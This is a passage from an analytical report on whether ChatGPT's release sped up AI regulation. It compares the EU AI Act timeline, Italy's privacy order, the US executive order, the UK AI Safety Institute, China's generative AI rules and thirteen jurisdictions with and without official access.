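| Council adopts its position | By the end of 2022 | 6 December 2022 |
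| Parliament adopts its position | By the end of 2022 | 14 June 2023 |
| Joint negotiations | About a year, from January 2023 | Just under six months |
| Political deal | By the end of 2023, he hoped | 8 December 2023 |

The deal came when forecast only because Parliament finished about five and a half months later than predicted and the joint negotiations then took about half the predicted time. So ChatGPT could have slowed the first stage and sped up the second.

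Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT slowed the Act. Parliament had to write rules for foundation models, its name for large models that other products build on. Visser (2023) noted in March of that year that ChatGPT had made the public aware of AI, but that Parliament's negotiations were moving slowly. That autumn France, Germany and Italy opposed strict rules on these models because they feared for their own start-ups. The dispute still put the whole law at risk in the final week. But the negotiations would have been difficult anyway. Tudorache told Fleming-Jones in October that foundation models were one of three main obstacles, along with exemptions for the police, especially over facial recognition, and the system of enforcement and fines.

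Much of Parliament's delay also began too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. On 9 December 2022, nine days after the launch, ETCentric's *European Council Weighs in on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) already gave the first half of 2023 as the expected date for Parliament's version. Before the launch, members had already been arguing about the definition of AI, predictive policing and who should check that companies complied.

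The short joint negotiations are the best evidence that ChatGPT accelerated the Act. Uuk argues that the chatbot made the gap in the draft politically impossible to ignore, and governments may have been embarrassed to let the world's best-known AI law collapse in a year when AI was getting so much attention. But the negotiators also had a deadline that would have existed without ChatGPT. Europeans were due to elect a new Parliament in June 2024, and an unfinished law would have been left to its members. In May 2023 Tudorache was already stressing the need to finish before the election, according to the headline of Agence Europe's *Despite “major battles” ahead*.

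Tudorache's forecast is a rough guide to what would have happened without ChatGPT, because EU laws often run late and he had reason to sound confident in front of an American audience. ChatGPT may have brought the Act forward by a year or more if it would otherwise have slipped past the election, but it delayed the Act by a few months if a simpler text would have passed in the autumn of 2023. The timetable fits a small effect in either direction better than a large one.

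ChatGPT's effect on the content of the Act is much clearer. Under the final text, every maker of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with lighter duties for most open-source models. Makers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. A model is presumed to belong to this stricter group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Unlike most laws about chatbots, these rules address severe risks. Parliament introduced the tiered approach in its June 2023 text, and Tudorache said the Council's text differed because ChatGPT "had not really surfaced" when the Council wrote it.

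This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows closely. Specialists had been proposing rules for general-purpose models since 2021, and ChatGPT gave politicians a reason to adopt a strong version. Adoption also depended on lucky timing, because the Act was still a bill open for amendment when ChatGPT appeared. If OpenAI had launched it two years later, the Act would already have been law, and new duties would have needed an amendment or another bill.

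Even with a bill ready, the duties were slow to take effect. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's launch. The Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until 2 August 2026, 44 months after the launch. Makers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

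### Italy's order

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' personal data to other users. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry on its own initiative after press reports about the bug, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March, 120 days after ChatGPT's launch, it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked access there. The authority already had this power under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018.

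OpenAI's executives met the authority on 5 April. In letters over the next two days, the company offered to cooperate and asked the authority to revoke its order. In Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the authority agreed to reconsider in return for concrete measures to protect users and the people whose data had been used for training. ChatGPT was back in Italy by the end of April, with more information about privacy and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. The regulator obtained these changes in about a month, without a law written for AI.

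In its full case, the authority decided in November 2024 that OpenAI had broken a long list of GDPR provisions, fined the company €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign (Chiara, 2025). A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, whose analysis appears in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), point out that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the annulled decision the only final one of its kind in Europe, so after three years of enforcement no penalty remained in force.

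Public access brought Italy's action forward, since without Italian users there would have been no service to restrict. But the authority acted only after an accident, almost four months after the release, as Birkland's work on focusing events would predict. Its complaint about training data could also have applied to a model that OpenAI never released, but the authority investigated only because a popular product had a fault. None of this concerned severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon, which are outside a data protection authority's mandate.

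### What moved the White House

Ben Buchanan, who became President Biden's special adviser on AI, was convinced of AI's importance well before ChatGPT. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* (2026), he credits a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more computing power, and GPT-3, which OpenAI announced that May. He and a few colleagues spent 2021 and 2022 preparing limits on exporting advanced chips to China. The administration imposed them in October 2022, "before the whole world woke up", as he puts it.

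So a government can act on published research and an early model without waiting for public interest. But the chip controls served mainly to keep China behind in military technology, and they placed no safety duties on American developers. Buchanan also recalls a small group of believers whose superiors were busy with the pandemic, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Experts with this much influence may be rare.

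GPT-3 also shows that public access alone does not attract much political attention. OpenAI removed the waiting list for its programming interface in November 2021, so anyone in a supported country could sign up and use its language models for a year before ChatGPT, but politicians took little notice. ChatGPT was free and needed no technical skill, which probably did more to bring AI into politics than public access by itself.

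President Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, showed him ChatGPT about six months before he signed his main order on AI, according to TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024). They asked it about an obscure legal case that Biden knew, then had it explain the case as if to a six-year-old, write a legal brief and turn it all into a song. Prabhakar recalls that he immediately began asking how people would use it, what other countries were doing and what the risks were. This is the clearest testimony that trying a model moved a decision-maker. But an adviser could have shown him an unreleased model instead, probably with the same effect.

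Chatbots were also only part of what impressed Biden. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, told Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software that can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Concern about such fakes led Biden to prioritize labelling AI-generated content. He also thought the government had responded too late to social media. Reed mentions, too, that Biden spent part of a weekend watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. By the spring, Reed was worried that the public was not alarmed enough, and he invited three outside experts to the White House, including the former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris, as *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order* recounts. Aides who talk to reporters in the week of a signing have an interest in telling a vivid story,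 but even their account includes many causes.

### The American commitments and the executive order

In May 2023 the White House first turned to the companies, asking the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to propose rules for themselves. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, recalls that the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, sent back his company's suggestions and told it to promise more. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from these four companies and three others. The commitments included testing by outsiders, which most of the companies were already doing, according to the Deccan Herald. Smith thought the method was brilliant because it spared officials from inventing impractical rules. It also let the companies write the first draft, and there was no penalty for breaking a commitment.

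Executive Order 14110 followed on 30 October, 334 days after ChatGPT's launch. It consisted mostly of instructions to federal agencies, but it also used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president emergency powers over industry, to make developers of the most powerful models share safety test results with the government. Fortune (2023) reported that the government could sue companies that refused. Officials had 90 days to begin requiring these reports, which put the start of the duty in early 2024, about a year and a half before the EU's rules on general-purpose models applied. The duty was narrow, since companies had to report their tests but not pass them, and it lasted only until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

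The order is the best American evidence that ChatGPT brought rules on severe risks forward, though parts of it built on earlier work. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan describes it as making more concrete what the administration had set out in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding paper from the month before ChatGPT's launch. That is a fair description of the sections on hiring, housing and health care. But the blueprint contained nothing specific to frontier models, so the reporting duty looks like a product of 2023. Biden convened his cabinet twice about AI that year, and it is hard to see him doing so if the subject had remained as obscure as it was in 2022.

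Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had visited Washington for years to give lawmakers tutorials on AI, and usually only a few aides came. After ChatGPT became popular, legislators and their staff packed the room. Because the speaker was the same, this is close to a controlled comparison, and it is good evidence that expert briefings alone had not been enough to interest Congress. Tudorache said in Axios' *An EU lawmaker reflects on a trip to Washington* (2023) that he found American lawmakers motivated to act in September 2023, unlike on his earlier trips.

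Congress became more interested in AI after ChatGPT but put no safety duties on frontier developers in 2023 or 2024. That interest also benefited the industry, because legislators who knew little about AI turned to the developers to explain it. Altman met more than 100 members of Congress in the first half of 2023. ChatGPT led politicians in Washington to take AI seriously sooner, but only the executive branch, which already had the necessary powers, turned that attention into a rule.

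### Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

Britain's first response focused on keeping up in AI. In December 2022 the AI Council, a panel of outside experts that advised the government, wrote a memo urging rapid action on foundation models to build national capability, according to the council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023). In April 2023 ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. The UK government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, cites ChatGPT and Google's Bard and says the taskforce will accelerate Britain's capability in this kind of AI. It mentions safety alongside adoption and economic growth.

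By the end of the year safety had become the taskforce's main purpose. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had publicly warned about a race to build "God-like" AI, took it over in June. When he arrived, the responsible department employed one AI researcher. Less than a year later his organisation had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its own progress report, AI Safety Institute (2024). The taskforce had by then changed its name twice, according to Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, and in November 2023 it became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), opens by calling ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity".

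The government launched the institute around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries attended, including the United States and China, and agreed on a short statement that recognised a risk of "catastrophic" harm from AI. *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that leading developers also agreed to give governments early access to their models, although there were few details. None of this was binding, and Britain maintained at the time that its existing laws were adequate.

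The British case supports the argument that public release speeds up the creation of institutions. The government credits ChatGPT, and a department with one AI researcher would probably not have built a large testing team that year without it. ChatGPT is a weaker explanation for why a programme to build national capability became a safety programme. The expert warnings of spring 2023 came before that change and probably mattered more. The institute also tests models through restricted access before the public can use them. Once such a body exists, officials depend less on public release to learn what a new model can do.

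### Counting regulatory events

Individual cases can mislead, so it helps to check whether governments in general became more active. In one analyst's hand-compiled list of AI regulatory events from 2015 to 2025, the rate rose from 0.15 events per month before ChatGPT's launch to 1.00 per month after it.

The increase is large but rests on few events. The two rates imply about 14 events in the eight years before the launch and about 37 in the three years after. If the analyst missed ten early events, which is easy to do when searching for them years later, the rate would have quadrupled instead of rising almost sevenfold. The list includes regulatory events of any kind, not just binding rules. A single law can also be counted several times, for example when it is proposed, voted on and takes effect, and some of those events can fall after ChatGPT's launch even if the law was begun before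 it. An average over eight years also hides any increase that was already under way by 2022.

The analyst also tested for causes, using data on Google searches for AI and on news coverage from GDELT, a global news database. Once the analyst controlled for search interest, the volume of news coverage did not help predict regulation. This suggests that any effect of the news on policy works through public attention. But the analyst could not establish that attention predicts regulation at all. Laws, coverage and searches may simply have risen together as the models improved.

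A clearer result was that search interest predicted more positive coverage (*p* = 0.006, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so strong a link), while positive coverage did not predict search interest (*p* = 0.905). This suggests that the public's curiosity came first. The months with the most favourable coverage were also among the busiest for regulators, which is weak evidence against the idea that only frightening news leads to rules.

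A simpler comparison better supports the claim that public release brought rules forward. GPT-3 already had many of the abilities that worried people in 2023. The American government and the Italian authority placed no duties on the makers of language models in the thirty months between GPT-3's announcement and ChatGPT's launch, but both did within a year of the launch. Better models and expert warnings also arrived in that year, but it is hard to believe that governments would have moved as quickly if language models had remained a tool for programmers.

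### Existing powers and speed

The same analyst found that the most consistent predictor of a quick response was whether a government could use an existing law. The responses to ChatGPT fit this pattern.

| Response | Days after ChatGPT's launch | Legal basis | Did it bind companies? | Severe risks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order | 120 | Privacy law in force since 2018 | Yes | No |
| US voluntary commitments | 233 | None needed | No | Partly |
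| US Executive Order 14110 | 334 | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Yes, a duty to report | Partly |
| UK AI Safety Institute | 337 | None needed | No | Yes |
| EU political deal on the AI Act | 373 | New law, proposed in 2021 | Not yet | Partly |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | 976 | The same new law | Yes, with fines a year later | Partly |

China also fits the pattern. *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) points out that China published rules on synthetic media five days before ChatGPT came out. China built on those rules and had new ones for generative AI in force within 258 days of ChatGPT's release.

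Governments that used existing powers bound companies within about four to fourteen months of ChatGPT's launch. The EU, which had to pass a new law, took 32 months, even though its bill was already well advanced at the launch. A government that started drafting in December 2022 would presumably have taken longer still.

Authorities do not always use the powers they have. Every EU country had the same privacy law as Italy, but only Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, also used existing law when it opened an investigation into OpenAI in the summer of 2023, but an investigation is a much weaker step than an order. With so few cases, the willingness of particular officials to act could explain as much of the difference in speed as the laws do.

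A government that acts quickly under an old law is also limited to the powers that law provides. Italy's authority could act only on personal data, and the Defense Production Act let Biden demand information but gave him no general power to license models. Both measures also did not hold up, Italy's in court and Biden's after an election. The AI Act took far longer, but it created duties designed for frontier models and an EU office to enforce them.

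The importance of existing powers weakens the case that public release makes governments act quickly. Italy's authority needed a public product because its main power concerned users' data, but the Defense Production Act has no such requirement. A president who had learned of a dangerous model in a private briefing could have invoked the Act to demand the test results before anyone outside the company had used the model.

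## Did places without the leading chatbots regulate later?

Places without the leading chatbots did not consistently regulate later. ChatGPT has never been officially available in China, yet China brought new binding rules on generative AI into force before the European Union or the United States did. Russia, Iran, Belarus and Hong Kong also lacked access and had adopted no comparable rules by the end of 2025, but neither had Japan, Singapore or Canada, where anyone could sign up. Official access to the leading chatbot is therefore neither necessary for a government to act quickly nor enough to ensure that it does. This does not show that ChatGPT's release had no effect, since the Chinese government was clearly reacting to it.

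### Where people could officially use ChatGPT

OpenAI supports ChatGPT only in the places listed in its *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, which in mid-2026 left out Belarus, China, Cuba, Hong Kong, Iran, Macao, North Korea, Russia, Syria, Venezuela and some smaller places. OpenAI does not publish a list of the countries it excludes, and other websites' lists of countries that "ban" ChatGPT are often out of date. For example, Afghanistan, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and Vietnam were missing from OpenAI's list in early 2023, but OpenAI now supports all five (Ukraine with some exceptions).

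Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, used news reports and archived copies of OpenAI's list to work out when access changed. Ukraine gained access in February 2023, Saudi Arabia in August, and Egypt, Cameroon and Vietnam in November. These dates can be a few days off. For Vietnam, the paper gives 6 November, the date of an archived copy, but Hoang (2023), in *ChatGPT allows accounts with Vietnamese phone numbers*, reported that people could register from 2 November.

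Brazil, Canada, Japan, Kazakhstan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan had access to ChatGPT from early on, according to MiniTool's *Supported Countries and Territories for ChatGPT*, a software company's copy of an early list. The service did not always work in listed countries. In *My country is appearing in the list of supported countries*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, someone in Mauritius was still getting a message that the service was unavailable, and someone in Kazakhstan could not add a payment card.

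Few of these gaps result from government bans. Surfshark's *DeepSeek is the most frequently restricted chatbot worldwide* (2026) counts 14 government bans on leading chatbots in 13 countries, and Italy's 2023 order appears to be the only one against ChatGPT. Surfshark sells software for getting around blocks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its count also excludes countries that had already shut out a chatbot's developer.

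In most places without ChatGPT, OpenAI itself decided not to offer it. Hong Kong's government, for instance, does not block ChatGPT. In *OpenAI availability in Syria*, another forum thread, a user asks why OpenAI still excludes Syria now that sanctions have reportedly ended. OpenAI warns in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* that people who use its services from unsupported places may lose their accounts.

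China's government had long blocked the ChatGPT app, but Chinese developers could still use OpenAI's models through its programming interface until the company cut them off in July 2024. No government had ordered OpenAI to do so, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*.

The difference matters because a government block is itself a form of regulation. A study that classed blocked countries as "lacking access" and found that they regulated early would partly be counting the block twice. Exclusion by the company makes a fairer test, though companies also consider local laws and sanctions when they decide where to operate.

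### China's rules before ChatGPT

China was writing rules on AI-generated content years before ChatGPT came out. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, traces these rules to their origins. He describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. A change in the real world, such as a new technology or business model, creates a problem. The ideology of the Communist Party and its leader, Xi Jinping, determines how officials understand the problem. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies then argue about solutions, and ministries turn some of their ideas into rules. The order varies, and ideas often go back and forth between the layers.

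China's rules on AI-generated content were a response to deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of people. Face-swap videos caught the Chinese public's attention and led regulators to consider the threat (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Between 2017 and 2020, regulators took stopgap measures and asked technical organisations to study longer-term ones. The technology company Tencent promoted the milder term "deep synthesis", which was later used in the title of the rules.

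The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content, published draft rules on synthetic content in January 2022. It finalised them with two other ministries on 25 November, five days before ChatGPT's launch, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. The rules cover text as well as images, audio and video. Providers must label content that might mislead people, check users' real names and keep the content within the Communist Party's political limits.

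China had a binding rule on text generators in force 41 days after ChatGPT's launch, and ChatGPT played no part in prompting it. This is a clear case of a government regulating ahead of the leading product. But public access to AI still mattered, because the worry about deepfakes started with face-swap videos, which people in China could already make and watch. Public use of that much weaker technology helped produce a rule that also covered text generators.

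### How China reacted to ChatGPT

Officials at the Cyberspace Administration soon decided that the new rules were not enough. Labels are useful for faked videos but do less to address the problems of a chatbot that can write on any subject. The rules also covered only internet services. On 11 April 2023, 132 days after ChatGPT's launch, the agency published a draft regulation on generative AI. Sheehan is certain that the jump in performance ChatGPT demonstrated, and the public interest that followed, prompted the draft.

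Hardly anyone in China had official access to a comparable chatbot when the agency published this draft. Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, had presented its Ernie Bot on 16 March, but only people with an invitation code could use it. Chinese officials and citizens learned about ChatGPT through the news, unofficial access and local companies hurrying to build rivals. So in China, a chatbot did not have to be officially available for its release to lead to a new rule.

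The regulation also moved quickly by Chinese standards. The agency took 90 days to turn its generative AI draft into a final text, compared with 126 days for its 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what people see in apps, and 301 days for its deep synthesis rules. Sheehan notes that the April draft covered almost the same ground as the deep synthesis rules, so there was less to work out. Still, without ChatGPT, the agency probably would not have written a second regulation on much the same technology within months of the first.

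The draft required both training data and a chatbot's answers to be "true and accurate", which no developer could guarantee because language models sometimes produce false statements. Scholars and companies objected in an unusually open debate, and the agency conceded several points. The final version, available in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires providers to take effective measures to make answers more accurate and reliable.

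Neuillé seems to overstate the case in arguing that ChatGPT made the deep synthesis rules, including their vocabulary, obsolete almost as soon as they appeared. The Interim Measures require providers to label images and video according to those rules. They also reuse the algorithm registry, a database the agency had created for recommendation algorithms, in which companies describe how they train and use their systems. Being able to reuse older rules probably explains much of the agency's speed.

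China's Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023, 258 days after ChatGPT's launch. Providers of any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the registry. This is formally a filing requirement, but in practice developers have needed the regulator's approval before opening a chatbot to the public. Baidu received approval and opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered with the central regulator.

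China had its rules in force 16 days before its first major chatbot opened to the general public. This order is the reverse of iterative deployment, and it shows that a government can require approval before release without stopping companies from releasing chatbots. But the Chinese regulator knew what to expect from a chatbot largely because OpenAI had already released one elsewhere.

### Content control and severe risks

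Most of the duties in the Interim Measures have little to do with severe risks. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prevent content that incites subversion, promotes separatism or harms China's image. They also have duties that would look familiar in Europe, such as guarding against discrimination, respecting privacy and intellectual property, protecting children from overreliance and handling complaints. Sheehan considers information control the overriding goal of China's AI rules, but thinks many of the people who shape them also care about AI's effects on ordinary people.

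A few provisions could help a government that was worried about severe risks from AI models. Providers must explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request, and when they find users breaking the law, they must act and report it. Regulators can order a company to suspend its service.

However, the measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, and they explicitly exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A developer could train a model that is very good at finding security flaws and use it internally without having any obligations to the regulator under these rules. Regulating only public services made sense because the main concern was what citizens would read, but it does not address severe risks from internal deployment.

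Later Chinese documents pay more attention to these risks, mostly without binding anyone:

- In February 2024 a national standards committee published technical requirements for the security assessment. They deal mainly with illegal content, discrimination and infringement of rights. A short passage also tells developers to watch for models that could deceive people or copy themselves, and for help with malware or with biological and chemical weapons.
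- Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to add visible labels and hidden markers to AI-generated content. This is a binding rule, and it is about deception.
- Version 2.0 of the committee's AI safety framework, from September 2025, discusses loss of control and weapons at more length. It is guidance.
- An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but sets no specific safety test that a frontier model must pass.
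- In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration published a draft on chatbots that imitate human companions, which is mainly about emotional dependence and the protection of vulnerable users.

China's State Council, roughly its cabinet, announced in June 2023 that it would prepare a comprehensive AI law, but the legislature had not passed one by the end of 2025. China adopted binding AI rules quickly, but it is a weak example of fast binding rules on severe risks. The Interim Measures therefore don't support either the claim that public release led to major gains in governing severe risks or the claim that governments deal with those risks without public release.

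### Thirteen places compared

The table compares places that did and did not have official access at launch. It includes rules that governments adopted by the end of 2025, even if they took effect in early 2026, and counts days from ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The last column leaves out AI laws without penalties and laws on narrow subjects, such as deepfakes in elections. The third column lists an early official step for each place, and for some places a different step would be just as reasonable a choice.

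| Place | Official access to ChatGPT | Early official response | First general rule on AI or generative AI with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Never | Draft rules, 11 April 2023 (day 132) | 15 August 2023 (day 258) |
| Hong Kong | Never | Privacy regulator's advice on chatbots, 13 September 2023 (day 287) | None |
| Russia | Never | Revised AI strategy, 15 February 2024 (day 442) | None |
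| Iran | Never | National AI document, 2024 | None |
| Belarus | Never | Hard to date | None |
| Vietnam | 2 November 2023 (day 337) | Voluntary principles, 11 June 2024 (day 559) | 1 March 2026 (day 1,187) |
| Canada | By early 2023 | Privacy investigation of OpenAI, 4 April 2023 (day 125) | None |
| Brazil | By early 2023 | AI bill introduced, 3 May 2023 (day 154) | None |
| Japan | By early 2023 | Privacy warning to OpenAI, 2 June 2023 (day 184) | None |
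| Singapore | By early 2023 | Discussion paper, June 2023 (about day 190) | None |
| South Korea | By early 2023 | Privacy fine for OpenAI, 27 July 2023 (day 239) | 22 January 2026 (day 1,149) |
| Taiwan | By early 2023 | Draft guidelines for officials, 31 August 2023 (day 274) | None |
| Kazakhstan | By early 2023 | AI development plan, 24 July 2024 (day 602) | 18 January 2026 (day 1,145) |

Two of the six places without access at launch adopted a binding rule, as did two of the seven with access. Thirteen cases are far too few for statistics, and a single law would change the result. The EU and the United States both had access, and they bound developers in 2025 and 2024 respectively. Adding them would make access look somewhat better, but China, which lacked access at launch, would still be the fastest to write a new rule for the technology.

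The typical place with access took its first official step within about 190 days of the launch, while the typical place without access took more than a year. This is what one would expect if public access shortened the recognition lag but had little effect on the response lag. Part of the reason for the difference is that the first steps in Canada, Japan and South Korea were privacy regulators' actions against OpenAI. Like Italy's, these actions concerned personal data and depended on there being local users.

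Places with access often started work on an AI law but failed to finish it, so public access evidently wasn't enough to overcome ordinary political obstacles. Canada's government introduced an AI bill in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, and the bill died when the prime minister suspended Parliament in January 2025. A commission of Brazilian jurists was already finishing a draft when ChatGPT came out. The Brazilian Senate passed a bill in December 2024, but a year later the lower house had not voted on it. Japan and Taiwan did pass AI laws in 2025, but neither law has penalties for companies that ignore it.

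South Korea's law is the most relevant to severe risks. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and set up a system for responding to safety incidents. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. South Koreans had been able to use ChatGPT for more than three years when the law took effect.

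Vietnam's AI law took effect 850 days after the country gained official access to ChatGPT in November 2023. This is a small test, but if official access sped up regulation, one might expect some movement soon after it began. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and Cameroon also gained access in 2023 and had not adopted a general AI law by the end of 2025. People in these countries had heard of ChatGPT long before OpenAI admitted them, so official access may have changed little in practice.

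### Estimates of the usual delay

A study by the analyst who compiled the list of regulatory events tried to measure how long governments take to regulate a new AI capability. It covered six milestones, including language models, driverless cars and protein prediction, in China, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom up to the end of 2025. In the study, China was the fastest on every milestone that had led to a binding rule. The United States and the United Kingdom had too few binding rules to calculate a median time.

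China's lead is probably real, but the averages are unreliable. The median delay for China is 10.2 months in one passage and 31 in another, which merges some of the milestones. The estimate for the EU is between 32.1 and 62.2 months in one passage and at least 62 in another. Because China's median triples with a different grouping, it is not a good guide to how long the next law will take.

The study also dates China's draft rule on generative AI to about 170 days after ChatGPT's launch, but the correct figure is 132. The mistake may come from the preamble to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures* (2023), which records that the agency adopted the final text at a meeting on 23 May, day 174. The study's figure of 258 days until the rule took effect is correct.

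The study counts the same Chinese rule as a response to ChatGPT after 8.5 months and to GPT-4 after 5.0. The second delay is shorter because GPT-4 came out when regulators were already preparing the rule, not because they acted faster. One could equally say that China took 41 days, because its deep synthesis rules already covered generated text, or that it has taken more than three years, because in January 2026 it still had no binding safety test for severe risks. The measured delay depends mostly on which rule one pairs with which capability.

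### Use despite exclusion

Many people in places counted as lacking access to ChatGPT could still use it, but comparing places with and without access assumes they could not. Bao and colleagues measured this among scientists. They took abstracts (the short summaries of research papers) from before ChatGPT, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained software to tell the two versions apart. ChatGPT's overuse of some words, such as "delve", helps the software do this. They then ran the software on preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before a journal accepts them.

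By August 2023 the software flagged about 22% of preprints from China, compared with 11% from countries with access. Ernie Bot had not yet opened to the public, so domestic chatbots can't explain much of the gap. Chinese scientists may have had more need for help with English, though chatbot use was still about two percentage points higher in countries without access when Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language.

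The measure is indirect, and the software also flagged between 2% and 4.5% of preprints written before ChatGPT existed. The study found no significant difference between the two groups in the first ten weeks, but few scientists seem to have been using ChatGPT for their abstracts by then, so a difference would have been hard to detect. More than 80% of the preprints from countries without access came from China, so the results are weak evidence about Iran or Russia. Scientists are also better than most people at finding workarounds, and have more reason to. By 2023 people in China could buy ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and access through intermediaries.

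If using ChatGPT makes people or officials want rules, places without official access, such as China, still got part of that effect. This makes the two groups of governments look more alike than they would if the exclusion had worked, so the similar numbers in the table are weak evidence that access has no effect.

Domestic chatbots also make it harder to separate places with access from places without it. In Russia, the bank Sber and the internet company Yandex both introduced chatbots in the spring of 2023, so Russians had something similar to try without OpenAI. If local products have the same political effect as ChatGPT, then Russia should count as a place that had access to capable chatbots and still adopted no general binding rule.

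### Government capacity and borrowed laws

China differs from Canada in much more than access to ChatGPT. The Cyberspace Administration can issue a binding regulation with the agreement of a few ministries, while a Canadian government needs Parliament's approval. China's leaders also want tight control over information, and a chatbot that can output anything to anyone threatens that control. These two facts alone might have produced a quick rule in any country.

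Authoritarian government can't fully explain China's speed, because Russia, Iran and Belarus are also authoritarian and were slow to regulate. Unlike China, they had no algorithm registry and had not spent five years writing rules on algorithms. When officials from China's Cyberspace Administration first met AI companies to discuss the companies' filings, they reportedly understood few of the technical details. By the time ChatGPT appeared, the agency had at least some experience and a procedure it could extend.

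Hong Kong and Singapore make a closer comparison, since both are rich, well-run cities with strong financial industries, but only Singapore had official access. Singapore's government published a discussion paper on generative AI in June 2023, a framework for it in 2024 and another for AI agents in January 2026. Hong Kong's authorities also published advice and guidelines somewhat later. Access did not change either government's preference for guidance, and neither had a general binding rule by the end of 2025.

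Countries also copy each other's laws, so the dates when they regulate are not independent. Before ChatGPT's release, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that other governments would adopt parts of the EU's AI Act. They might do this because they expect EU law to be well made, because similar rules make trade with the EU easier, or because the EU promotes its approach in international bodies. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to borrow from the Act, since China had often borrowed from EU law before.

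The prediction about timing was partly wrong for China. According to Sheehan, Chinese policy analysts had hoped to learn from the AI Act, but the EU was so slow that they had to go ahead without it. The prediction looks better for the countries that acted later. The laws of Kazakhstan, South Korea and Vietnam all sort AI systems by risk, as the EU's does, and they took effect within 42 days of each other in early 2026. Vietnam gained access to ChatGPT about a year after the other two. If local access had determined when these countries regulated, their laws would probably not have taken effect so close together.

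### When regulation delays access

Regulation also affects access. Google opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and expanded it to about 180 countries and territories by May, but not to the EU. According to Surfshark, Google postponed the EU launch because of privacy concerns raised by the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises the company in Europe. Google launched Bard in the EU in July, almost four months after the American launch, and in Canada in February 2024.

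Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, took longer to reach the EU. Its website opened to people in the United States and Britain in July 2023 and in the EU in May 2024. Anthropic did not explain the delay in detail. Many observers blamed European rules, although a small company might also have delayed for commercial reasons.

These delays can badly mislead anyone who compares countries, because regulation can itself delay access. The EU passed one of the world's strictest AI laws and received Claude ten months late. Strict rules, or the expectation of them, probably helped cause that delay, but the two facts alone could suggest that a lack of access leads to regulation. Rules may also have helped keep ChatGPT out of China, where censorship laws would have made it very hard for OpenAI to offer the service even if it had wanted to. The Interim Measures also allow the authorities to block foreign services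 that don't comply.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because companies may launch first where they expect few rules, which would make early access look like a cause of weak regulation. Correcting for this would require a group of countries that gained or lost access for reasons unrelated to their politics. Among the places OpenAI has excluded, Hong Kong comes closest to meeting this condition, but one city is too small a sample.

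All thirteen governments in the table knew that hundreds of millions of people elsewhere were using ChatGPT. The comparison therefore can't show what governments would have done if OpenAI had not released it. Testing that would require a model that the public could not use in any country.

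## What happened when a leading model was withheld from the public?

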